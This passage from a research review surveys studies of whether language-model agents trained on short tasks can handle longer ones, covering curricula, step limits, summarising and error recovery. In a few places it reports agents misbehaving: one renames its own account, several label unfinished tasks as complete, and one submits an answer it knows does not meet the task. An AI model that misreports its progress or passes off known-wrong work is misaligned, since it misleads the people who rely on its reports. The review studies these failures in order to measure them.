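*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used invented functions that the model couldn't have seen before. Each function changes a string of letters. One removes adjacent repeated letters, turning "aab" into "ab", and another puts each letter in quotation marks. The functions have meaningless names, so the model has to learn what they do.

An 8B model first learned 25 functions one at a time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on either single functions or pairs, and tested it on combinations of functions left out of this second stage. After training on single functions, the model scored about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer combinations. Training on pairs raised its success rate from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three functions and from 1% to 15% on combinations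 of four.

Practising pairs taught the model to follow the structure of a longer problem. Before, it usually ignored part of the expression or misread the order of the functions. Afterwards, it always recognised that there were functions to combine, and most of its mistakes were in applying a single function.

Learning to combine steps also helped in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of Countdown but gave it reinforcement learning only on the string functions. This raised its success rate on three-number puzzles from 17% to 35%, though it solved only about 6% of four-number puzzles. A model that hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely, so learning to combine steps couldn't replace knowledge of the task.

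*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect with larger models. Adding two-part problems to reinforcement learning improved success on three-part problems at all four model sizes tested. The success rate rose from 40% to 69% for a 4B model and from 58% to 78% for a 30B model. This is modest evidence about length, because the test problems had only one more part than the added training problems.

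Training on separate skills has been much less useful. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning greatly improved individual mathematical skills, but the models usually failed when a problem required combining two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks. It recommends training tool-using agents on whole sequences of tool calls as well as individual calls.

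Researchers disagree about how much practice combining skills a model needs before reinforcement learning can help. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model could solve each part of a problem separately, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts didn't improve its success unless it had first seen some two-part examples. Yuan's model needed no such examples, possibly because it began reinforcement learning with pairs, some of which it could already solve. A model that starts with longer chains may almost never earn a reward.

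A problem's structure can affect how hard it is for a model, as can its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown. The models could then handle problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and with unfamiliar arrangements of the calculation. They learned to solve problems that split evenly into two parts before those with one long chain of dependent steps, and some of the unevenly split problems stayed difficult. This matters for long projects because much of the work in them depends on earlier decisions.

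### Puzzles that differ only in length

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, tried to make tasks longer without making each decision harder. In Sudoku, for example, the rules stay the same when there are more empty cells to fill. The researchers found that added length alone made reinforcement learning unstable, because rewards became rarer and it was harder to tell which steps had earned them.

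Their solution was to reduce the number of decisions, either by letting the agent combine several moves into one action or by giving it intermediate goals. Agents trained this way also did better on longer versions of the task than agents trained without the reduction. The plain-language summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports better results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. It also reports that agents trained on shorter tasks could often do longer ones without further training.

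The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, according to labindex's *horizon length*, an online summary of the research. The same model failed with the full display in Nie and colleagues' table jobs. A small model can therefore extend what it learns to longer tasks in some settings. One difference between the settings is that a Sudoku grid has 81 cells however many are empty, while the table jobs add a table at every step. Another is that Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which lets a model practise on the results of its own mistakes.

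### Learning length from a related task

A model can also learn to do longer versions of one task by practising a related task at that length. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on additions of up to 16 digits, and the models failed on longer numbers. When training also included two parts of the procedure at up to 32 digits (adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where a carry occurs), the models could often do complete additions of up to about 32 digits, even though they had practised complete additions only up to 16 digits.

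The researchers found the same pattern with operations on text and with two ways of finding a path through a maze. Practice on one task helped with another only if the two shared part of their procedure, and the models seemed to reuse some of the same internal components for both. Long inputs alone weren't enough. Practice at copying the first of two 32-digit numbers, for example, didn't help with addition.

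The effect was fragile. Five training runs with the same data but different random starting values gave noticeably different results, and transfer worked best when the lengths practised in the two tasks were within a factor of two of each other.

Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of one 360M-parameter model saved at different points in its original training on ordinary text and code. Later versions did better on additions and mazes longer than those in their fine-tuning. Ordinary text and code may therefore provide some of the practice with long material that short exercises lack. This could partly explain why Nie and colleagues' larger models managed sixteen-step jobs without special training, though nobody has tested this.

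This suggests that an AI agent doesn't need long practice at every kind of long task. Practice on long data-conversion projects might help it with a payroll rebuild, for instance. But it would still need long practice at some related task, and the experiments give little reason to expect it to handle tasks much longer than the longest related one it has practised.

### Why some models transfer and others do not

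The results are easier to compare side by side. The percentages come from different tasks, so they don't rank the methods:

| Study | Model | Training | Longer test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, full display | 1.7B | Copying four-step jobs | 8 and 16 steps | 25% and 0% |
| Nie and colleagues, compact display | The same model | Copying four-step jobs | 8 and 16 steps | 100% and 90% |
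| Motwani and colleagues | 3B | Reinforcement learning on single problems | Chains of 2 and 4 | 37% and 7%, from 35% and 7% |
| Motwani and colleagues | 3B | Reinforcement learning on chains of up to 5 | Chains of 6 and 8 | 3.5% and 2.2%, from zero |
| Yuan and colleagues | 8B | Reinforcement learning on single functions | 3 and 4 functions | Near zero |
| Yuan and colleagues | 8B | Reinforcement learning on pairs | 3 and 4 functions | About 30% and 15% |
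| *Composition-RL* | 4B to 30B | Reinforcement learning with two-part problems | 3 parts | 69% to 80%, compared with 40% to 70% without them |
| Kim and colleagues | Mainly 1.7B | Reinforcement learning with fewer decisions | Longer versions of the task | Better than without the reduction |
| Cai and colleagues | Small models trained from scratch | 16-digit addition and related 32-digit tasks | Addition of up to about 32 digits | Often successful, but varied between runs |

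Practice at combining steps seems to matter most when training starts with single problems. Unlike a single problem, a two-step problem requires the model to carry a result forward, and going from two steps to three mostly repeats that skill. A lack of such practice can't explain the failure in the table jobs, though, because a four-step job already involves using earlier results.

The training method also matters. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model to copy its own correct solutions to pairs of functions, it never scored above 2.6% on combinations of three, compared with 27% after reinforcement learning on the same problems. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar difference in a task where a model rewrites strings of symbols. Copying stopped helping after early gains, while reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve new problems that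 it rarely could before. Nobody has trained a model on Nie and colleagues' four-step jobs with reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how much of that failure came from copying.

The length of training examples can also affect when an agent stops working. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents trained on the shortest recordings of command-line work gave up too early, while those trained on the longest kept going when they should have stopped. On one text-editing task, an agent trained on fairly short recordings succeeded in five of eight attempts, and the agent trained on the longest succeeded in three. Persistence does help on tasks where the agent has to recover from mistakes.

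The effect of model size is the hardest to isolate. The larger models in Nie and colleagues' tests did better without special training, but one of them also came from a newer generation. In *Composition-RL*, models of every size improved, and the two smallest improved most, partly because they had more room to improve. A result from a 1.7B model therefore doesn't reliably predict how a leading model would perform.

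### What sixteen steps can show about a month

Going from ten minutes to a working month takes about ten doublings. Nie and colleagues' longest test was two doublings beyond the training length, and Yuan's test on four functions was one doubling beyond pairs. Even perfect transfer in these experiments would leave most of that range untested.

Steps also don't convert neatly into human time. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent that renamed its own account took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only the renaming and one misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. An agent can turn a twenty-step task into eighty steps by repeating failed attempts. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that agents controlling a body in a physical setting can break down after only a few steps, while web agents may still be reliable after the same number. Completing sixteen steps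 in one kind of work therefore has no fixed equivalent in another.

The short experiments are still useful because researchers can change one thing at a time, which they can't do with METR's records. Nie and colleagues' result refutes the idea that mastering a short task automatically prepares a model for a longer one that uses the same operations. It also shows that a model can fail on longer tasks because of how a harness presents the work, even when the model knows what to do.

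The experiments cover much less of what makes a month-long project difficult. The table jobs supply the possible operations, redisplay the current data and make every mistake harmless. The agent doesn't have to divide up the work, remember why it made an earlier decision or undo an old choice that later work depends on.

A stronger test would give two copies of a leading model the same amount of training, one on software tasks of up to an hour and the other on tasks of up to a day, then compare them on week-long tasks. This would be expensive, because human experts would need years to complete even a modest set of week-long tasks for comparison.

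## Training language-model agents on tasks of growing length

Several groups, including OpenAI, train agents on long tasks, even though each attempt takes far more computing power than an attempt at a short task. This suggests that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over fully, since developers would otherwise have little reason to train on long ones. It doesn't show how much carries over, because even a small gain on long tasks might justify the extra computing power. Experiments that gradually lengthen agents' attempts during training are more informative.

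### How much an agent can learn from a long run

In reinforcement learning, a reward that is only a pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information. An agent that trains on tasks it finishes in ten minutes therefore gets at most six bits an hour. On tasks that take it 100 hours, it gets at most 0.01 bits an hour, 600 times less.

The gap widens if the agent usually fails at the long tasks, because a pass-or-fail result provides a full bit of information only when the agent succeeds half of the time. At a success rate of 1%, a result provides about 0.08 bits on average, and the gap grows from 600-fold to about 7,400-fold. Short tasks also provide little information once the agent has mastered them. At a success rate of 99%, ten-minute tasks yield only about half a bit an hour.

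Ord made this argument in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He guessed that an agent might write a million tokens while attempting a task at the limit of its ability, and so learn at most one bit per million tokens. A model learning to predict the next token of ordinary text can gain about three bits per token, even late in training. Ord cautioned that these figures are ceilings and that some bits are more useful than others. For example, learning whether a plan worked helps an agent more than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

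Ajeya Cotra described a related idea in a 2020 report, which the AI Futures Project quotes. Cotra's "effective horizon length" is the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model makes it better or worse. It depends on how soon the results of an action appear and how noisy they are. In the payroll rebuild, a test that catches a badly chosen hours format on day two instead of in week three makes the effective horizon much shorter, although the project is as long as before.

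### Getting more from each hour

Developers can therefore reward progress within a task. This matters especially for group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method in which an agent attempts the same task several times and learns from differences between the rewards. If only success is rewarded and every attempt fails, the agent learns nothing from that task. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Tev* that eight attempts all fail 66% of the time when the success rate is 5%, and 92% of the time when it is 1%.

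Hu and colleagues built 1,170 training tasks by working backwards from complete, hidden solutions. In one task, the agent must rebuild a retailer's database from damaged files. After every turn, software compares the agent's files with the correct intermediate results. The agent earns up to a quarter of a point for progress and a full point for passing. In one group of eight attempts, none passed, although one agent had built the whole database but failed to submit it. All eight would have scored zero under a pass-or-fail reward, but their progress rewards differed between attempts.

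A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way also did better on command-line tasks outside its training set. After a 9-billion-parameter model was trained on only the smallest version of the tasks, the share of tasks it solved within five attempts rose by 83% on part of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. This may be transfer from smaller tasks to larger ones, but the researchers designed the training tasks for that benchmark, so the model may also have learned about its subject matter.

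Even these training tasks are short. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast commercial model, took a median of 12.4 minutes per task, compared with half a minute to two minutes for tasks in five earlier public collections. People would take longer, but developers who use public data have had to train on fairly short tasks.

Developers can also run many copies of an agent at once. With 600 copies, 100-hour tasks again yield up to six bits an hour, but they use 600 times as much computing power. The agent still has to wait 100 hours to learn from any result, so it gets about seven rounds of learning in a 30-day month, compared with 4,320 for ten-minute tasks.

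Relying on transfer would take the fewest resources, because an agent could practise only on short tasks. *Reasoning Cache*, a 2026 conference paper, reports some success with this approach for reasoning. A model trained on short stretches of reasoning learned to reason at ten times its training length by repeatedly summarising its work and continuing from the summary.

### KLong and runs of several hours

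In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter open model mainly for PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents write code to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which makes ordinary reinforcement learning impractical.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate thousands of very long attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. These attempts did not fit in the context window, so the researchers cut each one into overlapping pieces and put the instructions and the paper at the start of every piece. A late piece therefore included the most recent work, but not all the work before it.

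They then used reinforcement learning with a time limit of two hours, followed by four and then six. When time ran out, another AI model graded the unfinished code against a marking scheme, so the agent could earn partial credit. The average scores on PaperBench rose at every stage:

| Training completed | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent training | 38.6 | |
| Copying pieces of long attempts | 55.9 | 17.3 |
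| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, four-hour limit | 58.7 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, six-hour limit | 62.6 | 3.9 |

Copying produced 72% of the total gain. It also lengthened the agent's average run from 115 turns and 1.5 hours to 733 turns and 8.9 hours. The pieces were short, but they came from long projects and included situations that arise only after hours of work.

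The six-hour stage raised the PaperBench score more than the two earlier stages of reinforcement learning combined. This is weak evidence that longer tasks get easier to learn, because PaperBench has only 20 papers and each stage added training as well as a longer time limit. Liu and colleagues compared the stages with one another, not with a model trained with a six-hour limit from the start, so the gain from lengthening the limit gradually is unknown.

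There is weak evidence of transfer beyond the six-hour limit. The model's test runs already averaged 8.9 hours before reinforcement learning began. If the final model's runs were about as long, practice on runs of up to six hours improved its work on longer ones. However, those test runs were on average only about 50% longer than the limit, and the model had already copied much longer attempts.

Reinforcement learning brought small gains on other benchmarks. The model repaired 314 of 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304, and completed 8 of 48 difficult command-line tasks, up from 7. It completed 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15. It reached at least the median human score in 6 of 22 machine-learning competitions, up from 5, though it did worse in some. Each of these differences could be due to chance. The software and command-line tasks take roughly a tenth as long as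 PaperBench, so any transfer to them went from long tasks to short ones.

### Raising the limit on steps

Other researchers have limited the number of actions an agent can take rather than its time. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained agents to use websites by having the model copy successful attempts. In an early experiment, they trained agents with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps, then tested them all with a limit of 30.

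The agent with the five-step limit learned quickly at first, then got worse. In the test it often stopped too early, with plenty of steps left, probably because only attempts of five steps or fewer had ever earned a reward, so it had learned to finish quickly. Short practice can therefore teach habits that do harm on longer tasks. Early in training, the 20-step agent came to associate success with aimless actions, such as trying random links, and it learned more slowly.

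Shen and colleagues then raised the limit from 10 steps to 20 and then 30 during training. They compared this schedule with fixed limits on two large sets of web tasks, using a 12-billion-parameter model:

| Training limit | Success on WebVoyager | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed at 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
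| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

The schedule beat the better fixed limit by 5.7 percentage points on WebVoyager and 2.3 on WebArena. On WebVoyager, training with a 30-step limit from the start gave worse results than no training.

While the limit was low, the agent's attempts got shorter during training. It began to go back to earlier pages and start new searches more often only after the limit reached 30. For example, when asked for an apple pie recipe with good reviews, it at first kept retrying the first recipe it found, but later learned to return to the list and try others. The agent seems to have learned this backtracking, a form of error recovery, mainly from long attempts. Short practice probably helped by making the agent competent enough to learn from longer attempts.

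Even the final agent was poor at recovering from errors and checking its work. When something went wrong on a site, it often returned to a search engine instead of fixing the problem there. In one case, the task required a software project from 2022, and the agent noted that the one it had found was from 2021 but submitted it anyway.

ScalingInter-RL, the training method in *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also raises the limit in phases. On a web-search task, an agent with a fixed limit of ten turns improved quickly and then collapsed, while one with a fixed limit of five improved steadily but soon plateaued. An agent with a rising limit eventually outperformed both. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the schedule scored 38% on search questions, compared with 34% for the same model trained without it, and 91% rather than 89% in a crafting game. On WebArena it scored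 26% rather than 22%, a difference of two tasks out of 50. In the crafting game, it solved one of the three hardest tasks, while the model trained without the schedule solved none.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, tested both schedules against fixed limits. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and shopping, and BFCL, a test of multi-turn tool use. They also tried a method of their own that adapts the limit to the agent. If nine in ten successful attempts take 22 turns or fewer, for instance, it moves the limit towards 32. The average success rates for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were:

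| Training limit in turns | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21% | 57% | 67% | 69% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31% | 66% | 60% | 64% |
| Shen and colleagues' schedule, 15 to 50 | 37% | 60% | 56% | 71% |
| ScalingInter-RL, 10 to 50 | 36% | 68% | 69% | 70% |
| Adaptive | 39% | 78% | 72% | 74% |

ScalingInter-RL beat both fixed limits every time, though sometimes only by a point or two. Shen and colleagues' schedule beat both in only two of the four comparisons. Fixed limits between 15 and 50 might also have done better. Zhang and colleagues tried a wider range of fixed limits on AppWorld. Performance rose steeply between 10 and 30 turns and then levelled off, while the compute needed for training kept growing.

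That plateau points to a limitation of all these experiments, which raise the step limit without making the tasks longer. A higher limit gives the agent more room to explore, but most WebArena tasks still need only about six steps. The schedules can make training more stable, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent could do tasks that require many times more work.

### Late starts and hints

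An agent can also practise the end of a task before it can do the beginning, as in the robotics and game experiments. In *Where to Start, How to Move*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) replayed the first part of a successful attempt and had the agent finish the task. They then moved the handover point earlier or later depending on how well the agent did.

In the tests, agents had to do every task from the beginning. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the method completed 60.7% of BFCL tasks of the kind it had trained on, compared with 52.0% after ordinary GRPO. On three kinds it had not trained on, such as requests with missing details, the best version of the method gained 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points on average, depending on model size. These tasks are harder, not longer, so the gains are evidence of transfer between kinds of task but not from short tasks to long ones.

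Late starts also reduced GPU use by about 8% on BFCL and 21% on AppWorld. These savings are far smaller than in Salimans and Chen's simplified problem, where an agent that starts at the beginning almost never succeeds. The 8B model could already complete 38% of the BFCL tasks before training, so it needed late starts less.

With late starts, the agent practises from positions that a successful attempt reached, which may differ from those it reaches by itself. To address this weakness, *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) adds a phase in which the agent trains from positions it has reached itself. DAgger, a method in which an expert corrects the learner's own mistakes, is based on similar reasoning.

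In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) changed the feedback that agents received but not the length of the tasks. During the first half of training, the software sometimes suggested a next action, such as going into the laboratory to find a metal spoon. During the second half, it sometimes gave fuller descriptions of the results instead. For example, a science simulator reported how much of the task the agent had completed.

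The agents then took the tests without this help. Across two model sizes and three training algorithms, they scored 2.8 percentage points higher on average than agents trained with ordinary feedback, so the extra feedback had taught them something they could use without it. But it also made one model worse at handling requests that lacked essential information. Its success rate on these fell from 41% to 34%, perhaps because it had learned to act on suggestions rather than ask questions. Such a habit could cause serious problems in a month-long project with vague instructions.

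### Training across several context windows

AI companies publish less about how they train their leading models. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows. When its window is nearly full, the model shortens the record of its work, keeps the most important parts and continues. OpenAI reported seeing it work on a task for more than 24 hours. The company listed some of the training tasks, such as proposing changes to programs, reviewing code and building web interfaces, but did not say how long they were. It is therefore unclear whether, or by how much, the 24-hour runs exceeded the longest training tasks.

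*Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, March 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor trains its model Composer to work on longer tasks. During training, Composer pauses to summarise its work, then continues from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so Composer learns which details it will need later. Compared with carefully written instructions for summarising, this training halved the errors caused by summarising and produced summaries about a fifth as long. An early version of Composer worked for 170 turns to get the video game *Doom* running on an unusual simulated computer.

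Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, used a similar method, which is now part of the training of GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter open model. With the same coding model, the success rate on software repairs ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on which model wrote the summaries. They then trained two smaller models to do both the coding and the summarizing. These gained 5 to 7 percentage points on software repairs and command-line tasks over the original models, which also used summaries but lacked this training.

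An agent never has to work from its own summary if the whole task fits in its context window. But developers can shrink the window so that the agent has to summarise during much shorter tasks. Li and colleagues used windows of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens. If the skill carries over, an agent that learned to summarise its work and continue from the summary on tasks of about an hour could do so hundreds of times in a month-long project. Li and colleagues didn't test this, because they allowed at most three summaries in both training and testing.

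### Transfer or cheaper practice

Most of these methods are more efficient ways to give agents practice on long tasks. KLong learned by imitating pieces of long attempts, the step-limit schedules ended at the highest limit, and agents that started late in a task were gradually given more of it to do. Some of what the agents learned in early stages evidently carried over to later ones. But the experiments provide little evidence that an agent trained only up to a certain length can succeed on much longer tasks. The clearest test was the web agent with the five-step limit, which did badly.

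Reducing the practice agents need can lengthen the tasks they complete without making each doubling in length easier than the last. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 full-length runs to learn tasks of a new length, and a curriculum reduces this to 200. Learning 20-hour tasks then takes 4,000 hours of running time instead of 20,000, but learning 40-hour tasks still takes 8,000. The number of runs would have to halve with each doubling, from 200 to 100 and then to 50, just to keep the running time constant. Transfer could reduce the runs this much if the agent had less to learn at every new length, but none of these experiments measured how many runs each new length took.

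## Separate tests of execution, error recovery, planning and tool use

When an agent fails at a long task, it is rarely clear which of its skills failed. Some researchers have therefore built tests that supply everything a task requires except one skill. Others deliberately introduce a fault and record how the agent responds. These tests are much simpler than real projects, but they can show whether a skill that works at step 5 still works at step 500.

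### Execution

Execution means carrying out a plan rather than making one. To test it alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, it received one word, looked up the number, added it to a running total and reported the result. If "apple" were worth 12 and "chair" −5, a model given those two words in that order should report 12 and then 7.

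The operation is the same at every turn, and only the record of earlier turns grows. The researchers tested open Qwen3 and Google Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have fallen to 50% only after about 69 turns.

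The models got a larger share of turns wrong as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried over from earlier totals don't explain the drop in accuracy.

### The effect of a model's own mistakes

The decline might come from the growing amount of text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text,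 and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. Or past errors may not have affected them because the software deleted their earlier reasoning and they didn't refer back to their old answers.

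Other remedies had mixed results. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only when those turns contain everything it needs. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) applies a similar idea to longer reasoning by having the model continue from short summaries. Telling models to recheck their totals was less successful because the checks used up the context window and the thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers barely helped.

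Self-conditioning probably affects real agents too. Sinha and colleagues read published notes on failed runs and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants) resembled it, as did 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a simulated household. These estimates are rough because an agent can repeat a failed action for other reasons, such as not having a better idea.

### How many steps the leading models managed

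For the leading models of 2025, the researchers put all the words into a single turn and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without reasoning first, even very large models could not complete more than six steps. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error per 10,000 steps. Models can therefore execute many steps in a row very reliably, at least when the steps are simple and the model can reason.

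Nobody seems to have published results from the same test on the leading models of 2026. The closest newer evidence is *ExeWorldBench* (2026), in which models write code for three-dimensional scenes where each event has to trigger the next. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of its score on short sequences, and so did Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness. GPT-6 Astra declined much less in OpenAI's own coding harness. The models had to design the chain of events as well as carry it out, so this wasn't a test of execution alone. But the results show that newer models still get worse as the number of steps grows, and that the harness affects how much.

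### More steps or harder steps

An agent can fail more often at long tasks simply because they contain more chances to fail. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check for other causes. Researchers would test the agent on each stage separately, starting from a correct version of the earlier stages, and multiply the success rates to predict how often it should complete the whole task. An agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes them only 10% of the time, its own earlier work is probably making the later repairs harder.

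Software benchmarks show gaps of this kind. *ChainSWE* (Peng et al., 2026) tests agents on a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the earlier ones had been repaired correctly for them, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own repairs. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix in a clean copy of the program. An agent that leaves bad code behind therefore makes its later tasks harder, even if its skill at fixing bugs hasn't changed.

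Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, looked more closely at which part of a long task goes wrong. Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records without reasoning first. For each record it had to add two numbers, keep count of the records so far, and say whether it had seen the record's code before. Serval scored these separately over 20 runs:

- The model copied the code or added the numbers wrongly on about 0.4% of steps throughout. The error rate may have risen somewhat after step 200, but the data are too noisy to tell.
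- It never lost count in 8,000 steps.
- The chance of a first mistake in recognising old codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

The model was no worse late in the run at recognising codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. It missed 28 of 160 codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and it increasingly reported new codes as old. So the skill kept working on equally difficult steps, but the longer task added steps that depended on much older information. Similarly, an agent rebuilding a payroll system may write code as well in week three as on the first day but forget why it chose a particular date format.

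The perfect count was fragile. When Serval inserted an irrelevant passage before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, although it added the numbers about as well as before. When he made one count in the record ten too high, the model continued from the wrong number in every run and never corrected it. Repeating the true count before each record fixed the error within two steps. Adding relevant text did not always help, though. After Serval began repeating the ledger's rules before each record, the model made recognition errors within 25 steps in every run.

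### Recovery from injected failures

The simplest way to test error recovery is to break one of the agent's tools. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions for answering them. Every question had at least two solutions. When an agent called the first function it needed, the software disabled that function and prompted the agent to try a different one.

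Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of the questions correctly when everything worked and 41.1% when it had to find another solution. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 38.4%. One model lost little accuracy when it had only three functions to choose from, so much of the difficulty lay in finding a substitute among thousands. No question needed more than three steps, so the benchmark can't show whether recovery gets worse on longer tasks.

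Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine newer models on ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks with several kinds of fault. Some faults produce an error message. Others return a result that looks normal but is wrong, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some go away when the agent tries again, while others last, so the agent has to find another route or stop. When the instructions warned the models that tools might fail, they recovered at these average rates:

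| Fault | Goes away on retry | Lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong result that looks normal | 28% | 18% |

Models did worse when they weren't warned about tool faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked. When they were faulty, it completed 22% on average without a warning and 42% with one. It could evidently deal with many of the faults but didn't look for them unprompted.

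The ToolMaze tasks range from about five tool calls to 11 on average. Recovery was best on fairly short tasks with one substitute tool and got worse on the longest ones. But the longest tasks also had the most branches, so length may not be the cause.

Among six open models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points in tasks completed with working tools, but only 5 points in recovery from errors. If the leading models follow the same pattern, recovery will improve more slowly than other abilities. That would be a problem for the transfer claim, which relies on recovery to make later doublings of task length easier. Six models from different companies are too few to establish this pattern.

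### Recovery from an agent's own mistakes

An agent's own mistakes often come without an error message. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* covers 2,518 runs on software repairs, command-line work and biological data analysis, in which people marked the first mistake. The agents still solved the task after that mistake in 30.5% of runs, and they never detected the mistake in 38.5%.

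Feedback from the task mattered more than the harness. Agents repairing software often overlooked their mistakes but recovered when the software's responses exposed those mistakes. Agents working in a command line were more likely to notice that something was wrong but stay stuck. The study supports limiting the transfer claim to easily checked tasks, where feedback can make up for weak self-checking.

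A step was also 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This is weaker evidence of self-conditioning, because later steps often build on a faulty one and mistakes cluster in difficult tasks. Isolating the effect of seeing past errors requires an experiment that changes the record of earlier steps, as Sinha and colleagues' did.

In failed runs, agents often have evidence of an error but don't act on it. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the final failure. In 88% of these, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 runs, but no response removed the fault. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found an explicit sign of failure in 40 of 47 failed coding runs. Both samples include only failed runs, so they can't show how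 often agents use such evidence successfully.

### Knowing what is finished

An agent on a long task has to know which parts it has finished. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested this ability with simulated customer-service calls to a telecoms company. Each message from the agent had to end with a label for the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. Software determined the correct label from the actual state of the customer's account and device.

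GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4.1 gave an acceptable label more than 90% of the time before they had changed anything, and 87% to 89% of the time once the task was complete. In between, only 6% to 12% of their labels were acceptable. Accuracy fell by more than half from the first fifth of this middle stage to the last for both models and for Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the wrong labels were for a stage the agent had already passed. Among the models that did worst in the middle stage, 10% to 18% of the wrong labels there marked the task as complete.

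Some newer models had the opposite problem. Once the researchers removed some extra formatting, GPT-6 Astra labelled the middle stage correctly every time, but it recognised only 48% of completed tasks as complete. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also much more accurate at labelling the middle stage than the end. An agent that is slow to declare a task finished wastes time, which is usually less harmful than stopping early.

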